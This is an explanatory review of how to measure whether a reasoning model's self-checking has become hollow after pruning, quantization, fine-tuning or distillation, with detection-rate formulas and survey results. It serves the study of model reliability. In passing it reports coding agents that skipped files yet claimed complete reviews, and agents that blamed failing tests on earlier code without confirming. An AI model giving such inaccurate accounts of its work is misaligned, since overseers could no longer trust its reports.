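# Detecting when a reasoning model's self-checking has been removed or degraded

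## What self-checking is and how it can become hollow

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it gives a final answer. Researchers call this working the chain of thought, or the transcript. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, credits the technique with large gains in mathematics, coding and science. It requires more computation every time someone uses the model.

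Most of a transcript moves the solution forward, but some of it goes back over earlier steps. Suppose the question is 17 × 24. An invented transcript might run:

> 17 × 20 is 340. 17 × 4 is 58. So the total is 398. Wait, let me verify that. 17 × 4 is 40 plus 28, which makes 68, not 58. The total is 340 + 68 = 408.

The model slipped, went back and put the slip right. The same transcript could also end worse:

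> Wait, let me verify that. 340 plus 58 is 398. Yes, that is correct. The total is 398.

The second check correctly adds the two numbers again but doesn't trace where the 58 came from. Someone skimming for signs of care would find the same signs in both checks.

Self-checking means that a model detects and repairs its own errors while it works, with or without announcing it. Checking language is wording that announces a check or a doubt, such as "wait" or "let me verify". Hollow checking occurs when a model still uses this language but has become less able to detect or repair its errors.

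Early evidence suggested that a model's use of self-checking words doesn't always reflect an ability to check its work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its first widely used reasoning model, tracks ten "reflective words" through a training run that rewarded right answers. Three experts chose the words, which included "wait", "verify", "mistake" and "check". "Wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the places where the finished model reconsiders. But *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the base model DeepSeek had started from already used "wait" and "verify the problem" in its answers to 500 mathematics questions. Such phrases became more frequent after training, but answers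 that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang et al., 2026) makes a useful distinction between a "rethink", which changes the approach to a problem, and a "recheck", which tests a result already reached. Rechecks are the concern here. A confirmatory check leaves the answer unchanged, and a corrective check turns a wrong answer into a right one.

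### Four ordinary ways of altering a model

A model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly the nodes of a network act on one another. Training sets the weights, and people keep changing them after release, mostly for routine reasons such as saving memory, increasing speed or adapting the model to a particular job.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies requests with target responses and adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more likely. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) describes the typical setting, in which an organisation with a modest collection of requests and responses from its own field wants a small, fast model that runs on limited hardware. Many of these collections contain answers but no working-out.

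Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger, usually larger "teacher" model. The glossary of the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives two senses of the word. In the older, narrower sense, the student learns to match a specific teacher's output probabilities. In the looser sense, it trains on text that the teacher wrote. DeepSeek used the looser method to make two small models that researchers now study often. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), it fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a Qwen model with 7 billion on about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. Large reasoning models are expensive to run, as *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) notes, so developers distill them into smaller ones. Training the student can also be inexpensive, since the *International AI Safety Report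 2026* mentions capable models that needed only 1,000 examples.

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. A common procedure runs sample text through the model and searches, layer by layer, for a sparser set of weights that gives nearly the same outputs. With weights W and sample inputs X, it chooses a Ŵ with at most S non-zero entries to make ‖(W − Ŵ)X‖² small. Wanda, a popular method, scores each weight by its size and the size of the input it acts on. SparseGPT, another popular method, also compensates for the errors that the missing weights cause. Pruning is meant to make a model run faster or fit on a smaller device. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to prune reasoning models, which is that their long transcripts make every answer take a lot of computation.

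Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each one less precisely, often in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. At 4 bits, a model with 8 billion weights shrinks from about 16 gigabytes to about 4. Companies do this routinely; NVIDIA, for example, publishes a quantized version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) observes that developers can also combine the techniques, for instance by distilling a model and then quantizing it. A deployed model may therefore have gone through several of them.

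None of these procedures is designed to preserve or remove self-checking. Pruning is meant to preserve the outputs of layers on sample text, and fine-tuning trains the model to predict the next word of each example. The phrase "Wait, let me verify" is common and easy to reproduce. Noticing that 17 × 4 is not 58 is harder, so a slightly damaged model might well lose that ability before it stops producing the phrase. This is plausible, but it needs to be measured. Someone could also use the same tools to weaken a model's checking on purpose.

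### Starting, detecting, repairing, using

A check improves the final answer only if the model starts the check, detects the error, repairs it and uses the repaired result in the answer. Any of these steps can fail while the other three work.

Current agents rarely seem to fail to start a check. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. They found the earliest point in each run at which the agent had a complete solution, replayed the run up to that point in a fresh environment, and used the benchmark's official test to see whether the solution was right when the agent began to check it. The agents started a check in 99.5% of cases. They detected 61.4% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49.4% of the errors they had detected. Language models labelled the runs, so the figures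 are somewhat noisy. An agent that can run a test can also check its work more reliably than a model rereading its own arithmetic, but either can fail to start a check, to detect an error, or to repair an error it has detected.

An agent can also claim to have checked something it never checked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of coding agents. In 68% of runs, the agents skipped files they were supposed to review, and in 80% of those runs they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files.

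Self-checks often miss a mistake because they repeat it. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined engineering simulations that agents had written, tested and submitted, but that failed an outside evaluation. In 71 cases (28.5%), the program and the reference calculation behind the agent's own test shared an unvalidated assumption or an error. The tests did run, but they were about as unlikely to find the fault as the check in the second invented transcript was to find the 58.

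*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) adds a task between detection and repair called localization, in which the model must identify the first wrong step. A model may correctly detect that a solution is wrong without being able to locate the error, in which case starting again is probably its best chance of repairing the solution.

A model can also fail to use the result of a check. Nguyen and colleagues pruned 60% of the weights from a 7-billion-weight model and gave it mathematics problems. Many of its transcripts never finished. Of those, 41% contained the correct answer, typically about 13% of the way through, but the model kept going until it reached its length limit, often repeating or "correcting" itself. Such a model can write plenty of checking language and still score badly because it fails to stop, so a study of hollow checking has to count unfinished transcripts separately.

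### Rates of detection, repair and false alarm

Five quantities are enough to describe what a check does to a set of answers.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | First-answer accuracy | Share of first answers that are right |
| *d* | Detection rate | Share of wrong answers that the check flags as wrong |
| *r* | Repair rate | Share of detected errors that end in a correct answer |
| *f* | False-alarm rate | Share of right answers that the check flags as wrong |
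| *b* | Spoiling rate | Share of false alarms that turn a right answer into a wrong one |

A check that never starts detects nothing, so it lowers *d*. A repair that never reaches the final answer lowers *r*.

People who read transcripts usually want a different number: given that the model checked its answer and passed it, how likely is the answer to be right? Bayes' rule gives

reliability of a pass = *a*(1 − *f*) / [*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)].

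Equivalently, a pass multiplies the odds that the answer is right by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*) (*Odds Law*, 2026). If the check flags nothing, the multiplier is 1 and a pass carries no information.

Pass reliability, the share of passed solutions that are correct, can be badly misleading on its own, as figures in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) show. On a 500-problem mathematics test, a model with 70 billion weights passed all 385 of its right solutions and 100 of its 115 wrong ones. Its passed solutions were correct 79% of the time, compared with 77% for all its solutions. A model with 8 billion weights flagged 135 of its 205 wrong solutions and mistakenly flagged 29 of its 295 right ones. Its passed solutions were also correct 79% of the time, compared with 59% for all its solutions. The two models' verdicts were about equally accurate overall, with 400 correct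 for the large model and 401 for the small one. Of these measures, only the detection rate shows that the small model was much better at catching its own errors, since it flagged 66% of its wrong solutions and the large model flagged 13%.

This lopsidedness seems to be common. *Verification Mirage* (2026) examined self-checks on questions about medical images, over 30 combinations of model and dataset, and found that the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer being checked was wrong. Luo and colleagues' terminal agents passed 90% of their correct solutions, but only 51.5% of the solutions they passed were correct. The second figure is low because so many of the first solutions were wrong; the published rates imply that roughly three in ten were right.

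### What checking adds to the score

Of the wrong first answers, a share *dr* ends up right. Of the right first answers, a share *fb* ends up wrong. So

final accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*dr* − *afb*.

Luo and colleagues use the same accounting, with the last two terms as "wrong to right" and "right to wrong". Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use an equivalent form in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. They asked eleven chat models each question a second time and recorded how often a right answer stayed right (1 − *fb* in the symbols above) and how often a wrong one became right (*dr*). Subtracting the losses from the gains matters in practice. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo began at 93.6%. The second attempt corrected 23.9% of its wrong answers, which added 1.5 points, but changed 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, which subtracted 3.0 points, so its score fell to 92.1%. Llama 3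 8B had more errors to correct and corrected a larger share of them, and its score rose from 71.0% to 78.1%.

If *f* is zero and two models each get 80% of first answers right, a sound model with *dr* = 0.60 finishes at 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 92%, and a hollow one with *dr* = 0.15 finishes at 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 83%. On an easier benchmark, where *a* = 0.98, they finish at 99.2% and 98.3%. The hollow model's *dr* is three quarters lower in both cases, but the gap shrinks from 9 points, which would be easy to notice, to 0.9 points. On a 500-question test, 0.9 points is four or five questions, which is well within chance if the two models answer separate samples of questions.

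Harder benchmarks do not solve the whole problem, because an altered model's first answers change too. A final score of 83% could come from the hollow model above, or from a model whose checking is intact (*dr* = 0.60) but whose first-answer accuracy has dropped to 57.5%. More worryingly, better first answers can hide a loss of checking. If fine-tuning raised first-answer accuracy from 80% to about 91% and cut *dr* from 0.60 to 0.15, the final score would stay at 92%, and nobody looking at scores alone would notice the loss.

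More rounds of checking help the hollow model less than the sound one. With no false alarms, the share of wrong answers left after *t* rounds is (1 − *a*)(1 − *dr*)^*t*. Starting from 80%, the sound model reaches 98.7% after three rounds and the hollow one 87.7%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the general version, which includes false alarms, and report that it closely fits the measured accuracy of chat models over five rounds. They assume that the chances of repairing and of spoiling an answer stay constant from round to round. But a check that keeps adding 340 to 58 will get 398 every time, so 87.7% is probably too high for a hollow model.

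### Telling hollow checking from its neighbours

A model fine-tuned on answers alone can learn to leave its reasoning transcript empty, incomplete or absent, and may still answer well. Twist and colleagues call this reasoning-trace collapse. A program can detect it by testing whether each response contains a complete, non-empty transcript. Hollow checking would pass the same test, since the transcript is present and well formed. Their definition is explicitly structural, so a transcript can count as valid without being correct or useful.

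Some models' self-checking was weak from the start. The 70-billion-parameter model that approved 100 of its 115 wrong solutions may never have done better, in which case its checking has not become hollow. Even unaltered reasoning models seldom correct themselves. Long and colleagues count 85 to 95% of rechecks as confirmatory, and *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the share above 90% for reflections after a first answer. A high confirmatory share is also poor evidence of damage, because if 98% of first answers are right, even a flawless check will confirm 98% of them.

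A model can also check its work without saying that it is doing so. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions a replication of DeepSeek's training in which the model corrected itself in complex ways without the human-sounding "wait, wait". A fine-tuned model that drops the phrase may therefore check as well as it did before, and a detector that counts phrases would wrongly flag the change in style as a loss of self-checking.

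Calling a model's checking hollow is therefore a claim that it has changed, so a detector has to compare the suspect model with a reference model, the trusted and unaltered version. If checking has become hollow, checking language should be about as frequent in the suspect model as in the reference model, but the detection rate or the repair rate should be lower. Compression research already makes this kind of comparison. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) divides each compressed model's score by that of its base model, and reports that one Llama model with half its weights pruned kept 84% of its score on knowledge questions and 40% on reasoning. However, these scores measure final answers, so they don't separate *a* from *d* and *r*.

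The comparison also requires that the two models make similar errors. A pruned model makes more mistakes than its reference model, and some of the extra ones may be easy to catch. Its detection rate on its own mistakes could then stay the same or rise, even if it had become worse at catching any given mistake. One remedy is error injection, in which the experimenter puts the same known mistake in both models' transcripts and lets each model continue.

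## What ordinary transcripts show about checking

Several groups have studied transcripts from models that nobody had tampered with, which gives a baseline for judging a suspect model. Most report that the models check their work often but rarely correct it. Few corrections can mean that the checks fail or that there was little to correct, and which explanation applies depends on how each group counted.

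### Checks that follow a first answer

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, keeps working, and reaches an answer again. Kang and colleagues used these repeated answers to measure what the extra work achieves. They collected 3,427 transcripts from each of eight reasoning models, with between 7 and 685 billion weights, on five sets of mathematics problems. They numbered the lines of each transcript and gave it to another language model, which listed every line that stated an answer or came within a trivial step of one. If the problem is to find the last three digits of N, for example, a line ending in N = 7000456 counts as the answer 456. The extracting model only has to recognise what kind of answer is required, not solve the problem. Human reviewers looked at 426 extracted answers from 100 transcripts and accepted 94% of them.

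A separate program marked each answer right or wrong. Kang and colleagues call the text between one answer and the next a reflection, and they classify reflections by what happened to the answer.

| Answer before | Answer after | Type of reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Neither |
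| Right | Wrong | Neither |

Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the transcript but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

A check counts as "confirmatory" here if it leaves the answer unchanged, whether it correctly passed a right answer or failed to catch a wrong one. The 90% figure is therefore of little use for estimating how often the checks missed an error.

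Kang and colleagues also tried to teach models to correct their answers. They fine-tuned two chat models on transcripts for about 6,000 problems, and varied the share of problems whose transcript included a corrected mistake from none to all. The chance that a wrong answer was followed by a right one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, and did not rise with that share. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, didn't help much either. In two models it raised first-answer accuracy by 4.6 and 7.7 points, but the contribution of reflections by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. So a model can get better at mathematics while its post-answer checking hardly changes.

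Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found even less correction in DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ. They sorted the steps of each transcript into 17 kinds of reasoning, mostly with an automated labeller whose instructions they had refined against their own labels. Both models often add a "double-check" after their first answer. DeepSeek-R1's double-checks turned only five failed answers into correct ones, all by changing the formatting. QwQ's double-checks corrected nothing and turned three right answers into wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1, at least, had errors to correct, since 158 of its 1,931 automatically labelled transcripts ended in a wrong answer.

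Most of the double-checks only repeated the earlier reasoning. Models rarely worked out why something had gone wrong. In one exception, DeepSeek-R1 noticed that a triangle had an area of 81 according to the coordinates in a diagram, although the problem gave an area of 288 for just part of it. It worked out that the coordinates were only for drawing the figure, and started over.

Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of the models had failed to correct a wrong first answer. They cut each transcript off after that answer and prompted the model, with worked examples, to look for causes, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The model reached the right answer in 43 cases. The models could apparently correct most of these answers, even though their usual double-checks had not. Because all 62 first answers were wrong, the experiment didn't measure how many right answers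 the same prompt would have turned wrong.

A second attempt can also succeed by luck. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions for a psychology test, critique the ones that failed, and try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But for 97 of the 120 failures the researchers classified, the new attempts repeated the same kind of fault. An improvement after reflection is therefore weak evidence that the model understood its mistake.

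### Few corrections or few errors?

The share of corrective reflections in these studies can't show whether the checks are useless. Suppose a model with a flawless check answers 100 problems and reflects five times on each. Its first answer is right on 90 of them. On the other ten, it corrects its answer at the first reflection and confirms the corrected answer in the next four. Only ten of its 500 reflections, or 2%, are corrective, even though the check caught every error.

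It is more useful to know how often wrong first answers were corrected. Kang and colleagues report the accuracy of first and final answers for each model and problem set, which allows a rough estimate. The last column below divides the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong.

| Model | Problems | First answers right | Final answers right | Gain as a share of wrong first answers |
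|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | AIME 2025 | 85.8% | 86.2% | 3% |
| | Olympiad Bench | 78.4% | 82.6% | 19% |
| | MATH-500 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2025 | 33.8% | 35.4% | 2% |
| | Olympiad Bench | 59.0% | 64.3% | 13% |
| | MATH-500 | 85.2% | 90.8% | 38% |

AIME is a difficult American school competition, and MATH-500 is a much easier set. On MATH-500, the larger model gained only 3.2 points but seems to have corrected about two thirds of its wrong first answers. That estimate is probably too high, because the extracting model sometimes misreads an answer, and a few misreadings matter when only 4.8% of first answers are wrong. Even so, corrections are rare on easy problems largely because there are few errors to correct. On AIME 2025, the small model got two thirds of its first answers wrong and gained only 1.6 points, so the pessimistic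 reading is about right there.

Averaged over all five problem sets, the eight models' gains equal 7% to 19% of their wrong first answers. That is modest, but well above what a reader would expect from "under 2%". When Kang and colleagues stopped one model at its first answer, its accuracy fell by 3.8 points.

Counting from the first complete answer also leaves out the checking that came before it. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined this earlier checking by dividing 1,260 transcripts into steps and labelling the relations between them, such as "this step follows from that one" or "this step contradicts that one". People annotated another 31 transcripts by hand to establish the scheme, and language models annotated the 1,260. The transcripts contained an average of 19.1 local checks, in which the model re-examined a step within the next few lines, and 6.1 checks of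 the final answer.

Local checks did some good. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, 64% of the original steps were right, compared with 84% of their replacements. The replacements were also more likely to lead to a correct final answer (20% against 5%). The 64% figure suggests that models often "correct" steps that were already right.

First-answer accuracy (*a* in the earlier formulas) therefore already reflects local checks. A model that could no longer catch a slip two lines after making it would give worse first answers, and an evaluator who compared only first and final answers would wrongly attribute the drop to weaker problem-solving. To tell these causes apart, the evaluator has to look at errors inside the working.

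Many errors in a model's working don't need correcting. Lee and colleagues found that 79.6% of wrong steps played no part in the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still right, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. An evaluator who counted every uncorrected wrong step as a missed error would therefore judge the model's checking to be much worse than it is.

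### Agents whose first solutions are usually wrong

Agents that work at a command line give a fairer test, because their first solutions are wrong more often than right. Their checks also bring in outside evidence, such as compiler error messages. Luo and colleagues ran ten agents three times each on the 89 tasks in the TerminalBench 2.1 benchmark and compared each agent's verdict on its first complete solution with whether that solution was correct.

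To find the first complete solution in each run, three language models read the run's record, without seeing its official result, and voted on the command after which such a solution first existed. A solution counted as complete if the agent could have submitted it, even if it was wrong. The researchers then replayed the run up to that command and applied the official test, which the agent couldn't see. This worked for 98% of the runs they tried.

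The three language models also classified the agent's first round of checks, up to the first change those checks prompted. Only outside evidence counted, such as running the program, compiling it or inspecting a file it had produced. A remark that the solution "looks correct" didn't count.

In one task, an agent built on the model GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that the order of addition doesn't matter, using the proof-checking program Coq. The agent wrote a full proof, which the replay showed was wrong. When the agent compiled it, Coq rejected line 13. The agent saw that it had applied an assumption in the wrong direction, rewrote the step and compiled the proof successfully. Luo and colleagues count this run as a wrong solution that the agent detected and repaired.

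Most runs went less smoothly. The agents checked nearly every solution, and 92.65% of the solutions they flagged were wrong. But they missed almost four in ten of the wrong solutions and repaired only about half of the errors they detected. These figures are averages, and the agents differed widely.

| Model behind the agent | First solutions right | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Passed solutions right | Final accuracy |
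|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 29.8% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 67.9% | 55.8% | 77.2% |
| Opus-4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 67.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| Mean of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 51.5% | 57.3% |

The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, detected a larger share of its errors than GPT-5.5 did, but its passes were much less trustworthy because far fewer of its solutions were right to begin with. A pass multiplies the odds that a solution is right by about 3.1 for Qwen3.5-9B and by only 1.8 for GPT-5.5. But the odds before checking are about one to seven for Qwen3.5-9B and nearly even for GPT-5.5.

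Stronger models probably detect fewer of their errors because the errors they still make are harder to see. A crash, for example, is easier to catch than a misreading of the instructions. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports something similar for older chat models. The most accurate model, which got 94% of its answers right, corrected 16.7% of its errors, while two weaker models corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. Detection rates were also a poor predictor of correction rates. One of the weaker models detected 81.5% of its errors and the other only 10.1%, although they corrected similar shares. So neither a low detection rate nor a low correction rate is enough on its own to prove that a model's self-checking has been damaged.

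The agents' final scores are strong evidence that checking can help. Between the first complete solution and the end of the run, accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points, and by at least 14.6 points for every agent. Kang and colleagues' mathematics models gained at most 3.5 points. The agents had far more wrong solutions to repair, and their tools could show them what was wrong.

The average detection rate of 61.4% covers only the first round of checks, which Luo and colleagues classified. Multiplied together, the published rates for each agent imply that errors exposed in that round and then repaired account for roughly 18 or 19 of the 25.4 points. The remaining points must come mostly from wrong solutions that got through the first round and that the agent improved later, perhaps after a further check or perhaps just by continuing to work. The agents may therefore well have caught more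 errors before they finished than the 61.4% rate indicates.

There are other reasons to treat the exact figures with some caution. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the three judging models got all of their labels right 77% to 87% of the time. All ten agents also used the same software framework, and a different one could change how they check. The near-universal checking does seem to come from the models themselves, since the framework's instructions don't tell an agent to verify its work.

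### Passed tests that miss the error

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, studied ten newer coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and found their self-tests even less informative. Each agent built a software feature in stages, extending its own earlier code, while hidden tests checked whether each stage worked. The agent's last self-test passed in 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so a passing self-test was almost no evidence that the new behaviour worked.

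This doesn't contradict the terminal agents' higher detection rate. Luo and colleagues tested each solution before the agent had repaired it, and Wang and colleagues looked at the last self-test of a stage. By then an agent has usually fixed the errors its tests can find, so those that remain are mainly ones they can't. An evaluator who looks only at the end of a transcript will nearly always underestimate how much the checking achieved.

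Even so, in stages that followed a failed one, the agents failed to notice the earlier error 94.9% of the time. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34, so detection was the main obstacle. In 367 stages the last self-test failed, and in 321 of these the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. The agent had confirmed this in only 23 cases by running the same test on the code it started from. The agents may sometimes have been right, since 45.2% of the stages with a failing self-test passed the hidden tests.

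A test can also cover the right requirement but expect the wrong result. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent had tested every requirement and passed its own tests but failed the hidden ones. In 34 of them, the agent's specifications explicitly stated the behaviour it got wrong. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* describes simpler failures among its engineering simulations. In 15 cases the agent changed its program after the tests passed and submitted it without retesting, and in 11 the tests were too lenient to catch a meaningful numerical error. In all of these cases the transcript contains a real test that passed, so someone looking for hollow checking would have to read what the test compared.

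### What counts of checking phrases can show

Counting phrases takes much less compute than replaying an agent's work, but in unaltered models the count doesn't seem to track the quality of the checking. Long and colleagues had GPT-5 label every step in transcripts from four reasoning models, and often about a third or more of the steps were reflective. The share was highest on MATH-500 for all four models, although its problems are easier than AIME's and so leave less to correct. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in how often a model stated an answer. Magistral-Small, from the French company Mistral, did so 9.3 times per transcript on MATH-500 and 3.9 times on AIME 2024.

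Phrases such as "wait" can also be a sign that a model is struggling. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million transcripts from small Qwen and Llama models at different points in their training on crosswords, mathematics and sliding-block puzzles. About 6.3% of the transcripts contained a visible change of approach partway through, and these were typically less accurate than the others. That doesn't prove that changing course did harm, since a model is probably more likely to change course when its first approach is failing. In a separate experiment, the researchers added a sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider" and had the model try again. When the first attempt had shown high uncertainty, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.41 points. Reconsidering can evidently help, but the models didn't reliably do it at the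 right moments.

The content of a model's comments on its own steps is more informative than their frequency. In Lee and colleagues' transcripts from three reasoning models, 78.1% of the steps that the model commented on favourably were correct, compared with 66.2% of those it was unsure about and 45.6% of those it criticised. The comments are therefore an imperfect guide to correctness. This suggests measuring the gap in accuracy between favoured and criticised steps rather than counting phrases. The gap should shrink if fine-tuning or pruning leaves the comments in place but weakens their connection to whether the steps are correct.

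The normal level also differs between models. Chen and colleagues found that self-monitoring steps were associated with correct answers in a newer model, MiniMax-M2, but not in the older models they studied. A threshold taken from DeepSeek-R1 could therefore be quite wrong for another model. Comparing a suspect model's phrase count with that of its own reference model can show whether the style of checking has changed on a given set of problems, but not whether the checks still find errors.

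The number of visible corrections is misleading unless the evaluator divides it by the number of cases that contain an error. Suppose a sound model gets 95% of its first answers right and corrects 60% of the wrong ones, so it makes three corrections per 100 problems. A damaged model that gets only 60% of its first answers right and corrects 15% of the wrong ones makes six. The damaged model therefore appears twice as good at correcting itself by the raw count.

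Counting only wrong first answers gives 60% and 15%, which puts the models in the correct order, but it also makes the sample much smaller, especially on an easy benchmark. Harder problems produce more errors, but even an unaltered model seldom corrects them, as the AIME and MATH-500 figures show. The evaluator therefore needs problems that the reference model often gets wrong at first but corrects a fair share of the time.

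## Before-and-after experiments with pruning and quantization

Compression lends itself to before-and-after comparison because researchers have both the original model and the altered one, can give both the same problems, and know what changed. In these experiments, heavy compression consistently damaged long reasoning, but the damage didn't always look the same in the transcripts. In one study most of the model's distinct checks disappeared, while in another the model expressed doubt much more often even as its answers got worse.

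### Removing whole layers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each adjusting the output of the layer below. While the pruning described earlier sets individual weights to zero throughout the model, layer pruning removes entire layers, on the theory that many of them change their input very little. ShortGPT, a popular method, measures how closely each layer's output resembles its input and removes the layers that change their input least.

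Earlier tests suggested that removing layers from a model barely hurts its performance, but they mostly used questions with short answers. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed one to three layers from two reasoning models, s1.1-7B (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers). They used ShortGPT, reverse-order pruning and LaCo. Reverse-order pruning removes layers from the top down, starting just below the last one, while LaCo merges neighbouring layers instead of deleting them. They then tested each model on mathematics and science problems with a thinking budget of 512 to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words).

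Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, declined only gradually as ShortGPT removed layers. Its score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 fell sharply after one layer was removed and was close to zero after a tenth of the layers were removed. The decline was less steep when averaged over the three methods, but with the largest thinking budget the model still solved only about 45% of the AIME problems after losing one layer and 15% after losing two. A developer who tested the pruned model only on MMLU would have missed nearly all of this decline.

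Many of the pruned models also got stuck repeating themselves. Wang and colleagues counted a transcript as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least ten times. The share of looping transcripts from s1.1-7B rose from 30% to between 63% and 100%, depending on the method and the number of layers removed. Qwen3-8B's share rose from 10% to between 40% and 100% with ShortGPT and reverse-order pruning, but didn't rise with LaCo.

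Some of the loops consist of checking language. One problem is to count the integers *k* that give an equation exactly one real solution. With one layer removed, s1.1-7B found *k* = 8, which is one of the right values. It then kept writing "But wait, let me check" as it went over the same negative values of *k* without ever determining whether they worked.

### Checks that returned without the accuracy

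To measure the checking itself, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, read s1.1-7B's AIME 2024 transcripts. GPT-4o mini counted how often s1.1-7B verified a result, how often it backtracked after finding an error, and how often it broke the problem into subgoals. The count excluded unproductive loops and repetitions. The researchers then fine-tuned the pruned models on worked reasoning and repeated the count.

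The unpruned model averaged 2.17 verifications per transcript, and 30% of its transcripts looped.

| Pruning method | Layers removed | Looping transcripts after pruning | Verifications after pruning | Verifications after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShortGPT | 1 | 83% | 0.87 | 2.33 |
| ShortGPT | 2 | 87% | 0.47 | 2.03 |
| Reverse-order | 1 | 97% | 0.43 | 1.97 |
| Reverse-order | 2 | 63% | 0.00 | 2.00 |
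| LaCo | 1 | 77% | 0.87 | 2.03 |
| LaCo | 2 | 100% | 0.90 | 2.70 |

Averaged over the six pruned models, verifications fell from 2.17 to 0.59 and then returned to 2.18. Looping disappeared completely.

By Wang and colleagues' own count, the pruned models checked their work about as often after fine-tuning as they had before pruning. Verification returned to at least 91% of its original frequency in every model and exceeded it in two. Backtracking exceeded its original frequency in four. The paper's text gives a different impression, because Wang and colleagues write that in most cases fine-tuning failed to bring these behaviours back to the unpruned level. That is true of 12 of the 18 averages they report, but six of those 12 are for subgoals, which recovered to only about 72% of their original frequency.

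Wang and colleagues report that even after full fine-tuning, the pruned models' accuracy was far below that of the unpruned models. They plot these results in a chart without listing the values. They do list exact values for LoRA, a lighter kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The pruned s1.1-7B models fine-tuned with LoRA solved at most three of the 30 AIME problems. The fully fine-tuned ones probably did somewhat better, since full fine-tuning generally beat LoRA in the study.

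One transcript shows a model submitting an answer that had failed its own check. The problem asks for the smallest prime *p* whose square divides *n*⁴ + 1 for some *n*, and then for the smallest number *m* for which *p*² divides *m*⁴ + 1. The right answer is 110, with *p* = 17. After losing one layer, s1.1-7B repeated a single statement about 17 until it reached its length limit. After fine-tuning, it tested small primes systematically but settled, wrongly, on 11. It noted that *m*⁴ + 1 had to be a multiple of 121 and tried *m* = 5. It wrote that 626 leaves a remainder of 120, then gave 5 as its answer. The true remainder is 21, but either remainder rules out 5.

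This looks a lot like hollow checking, but the study can't establish that. The averages imply one transcript per problem, so the original model's average of 2.17 comes from only 65 verifications, counted by a small language model. More importantly, nobody recorded whether each verification examined a wrong step or caught the error. The low accuracy doesn't establish hollow checking either, because even unaltered models correct very few of their wrong answers on AIME, as Kang and colleagues' figures showed. A collapse on that test is therefore mostly a sign of worse problem-solving.

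Because the count left out loops, a pruned model could write "wait, let me check" a hundred times and score close to zero. Although the distinct checks disappeared after pruning, a program that simply counted phrases might have found more checking phrases than before.

### Pruning individual weights

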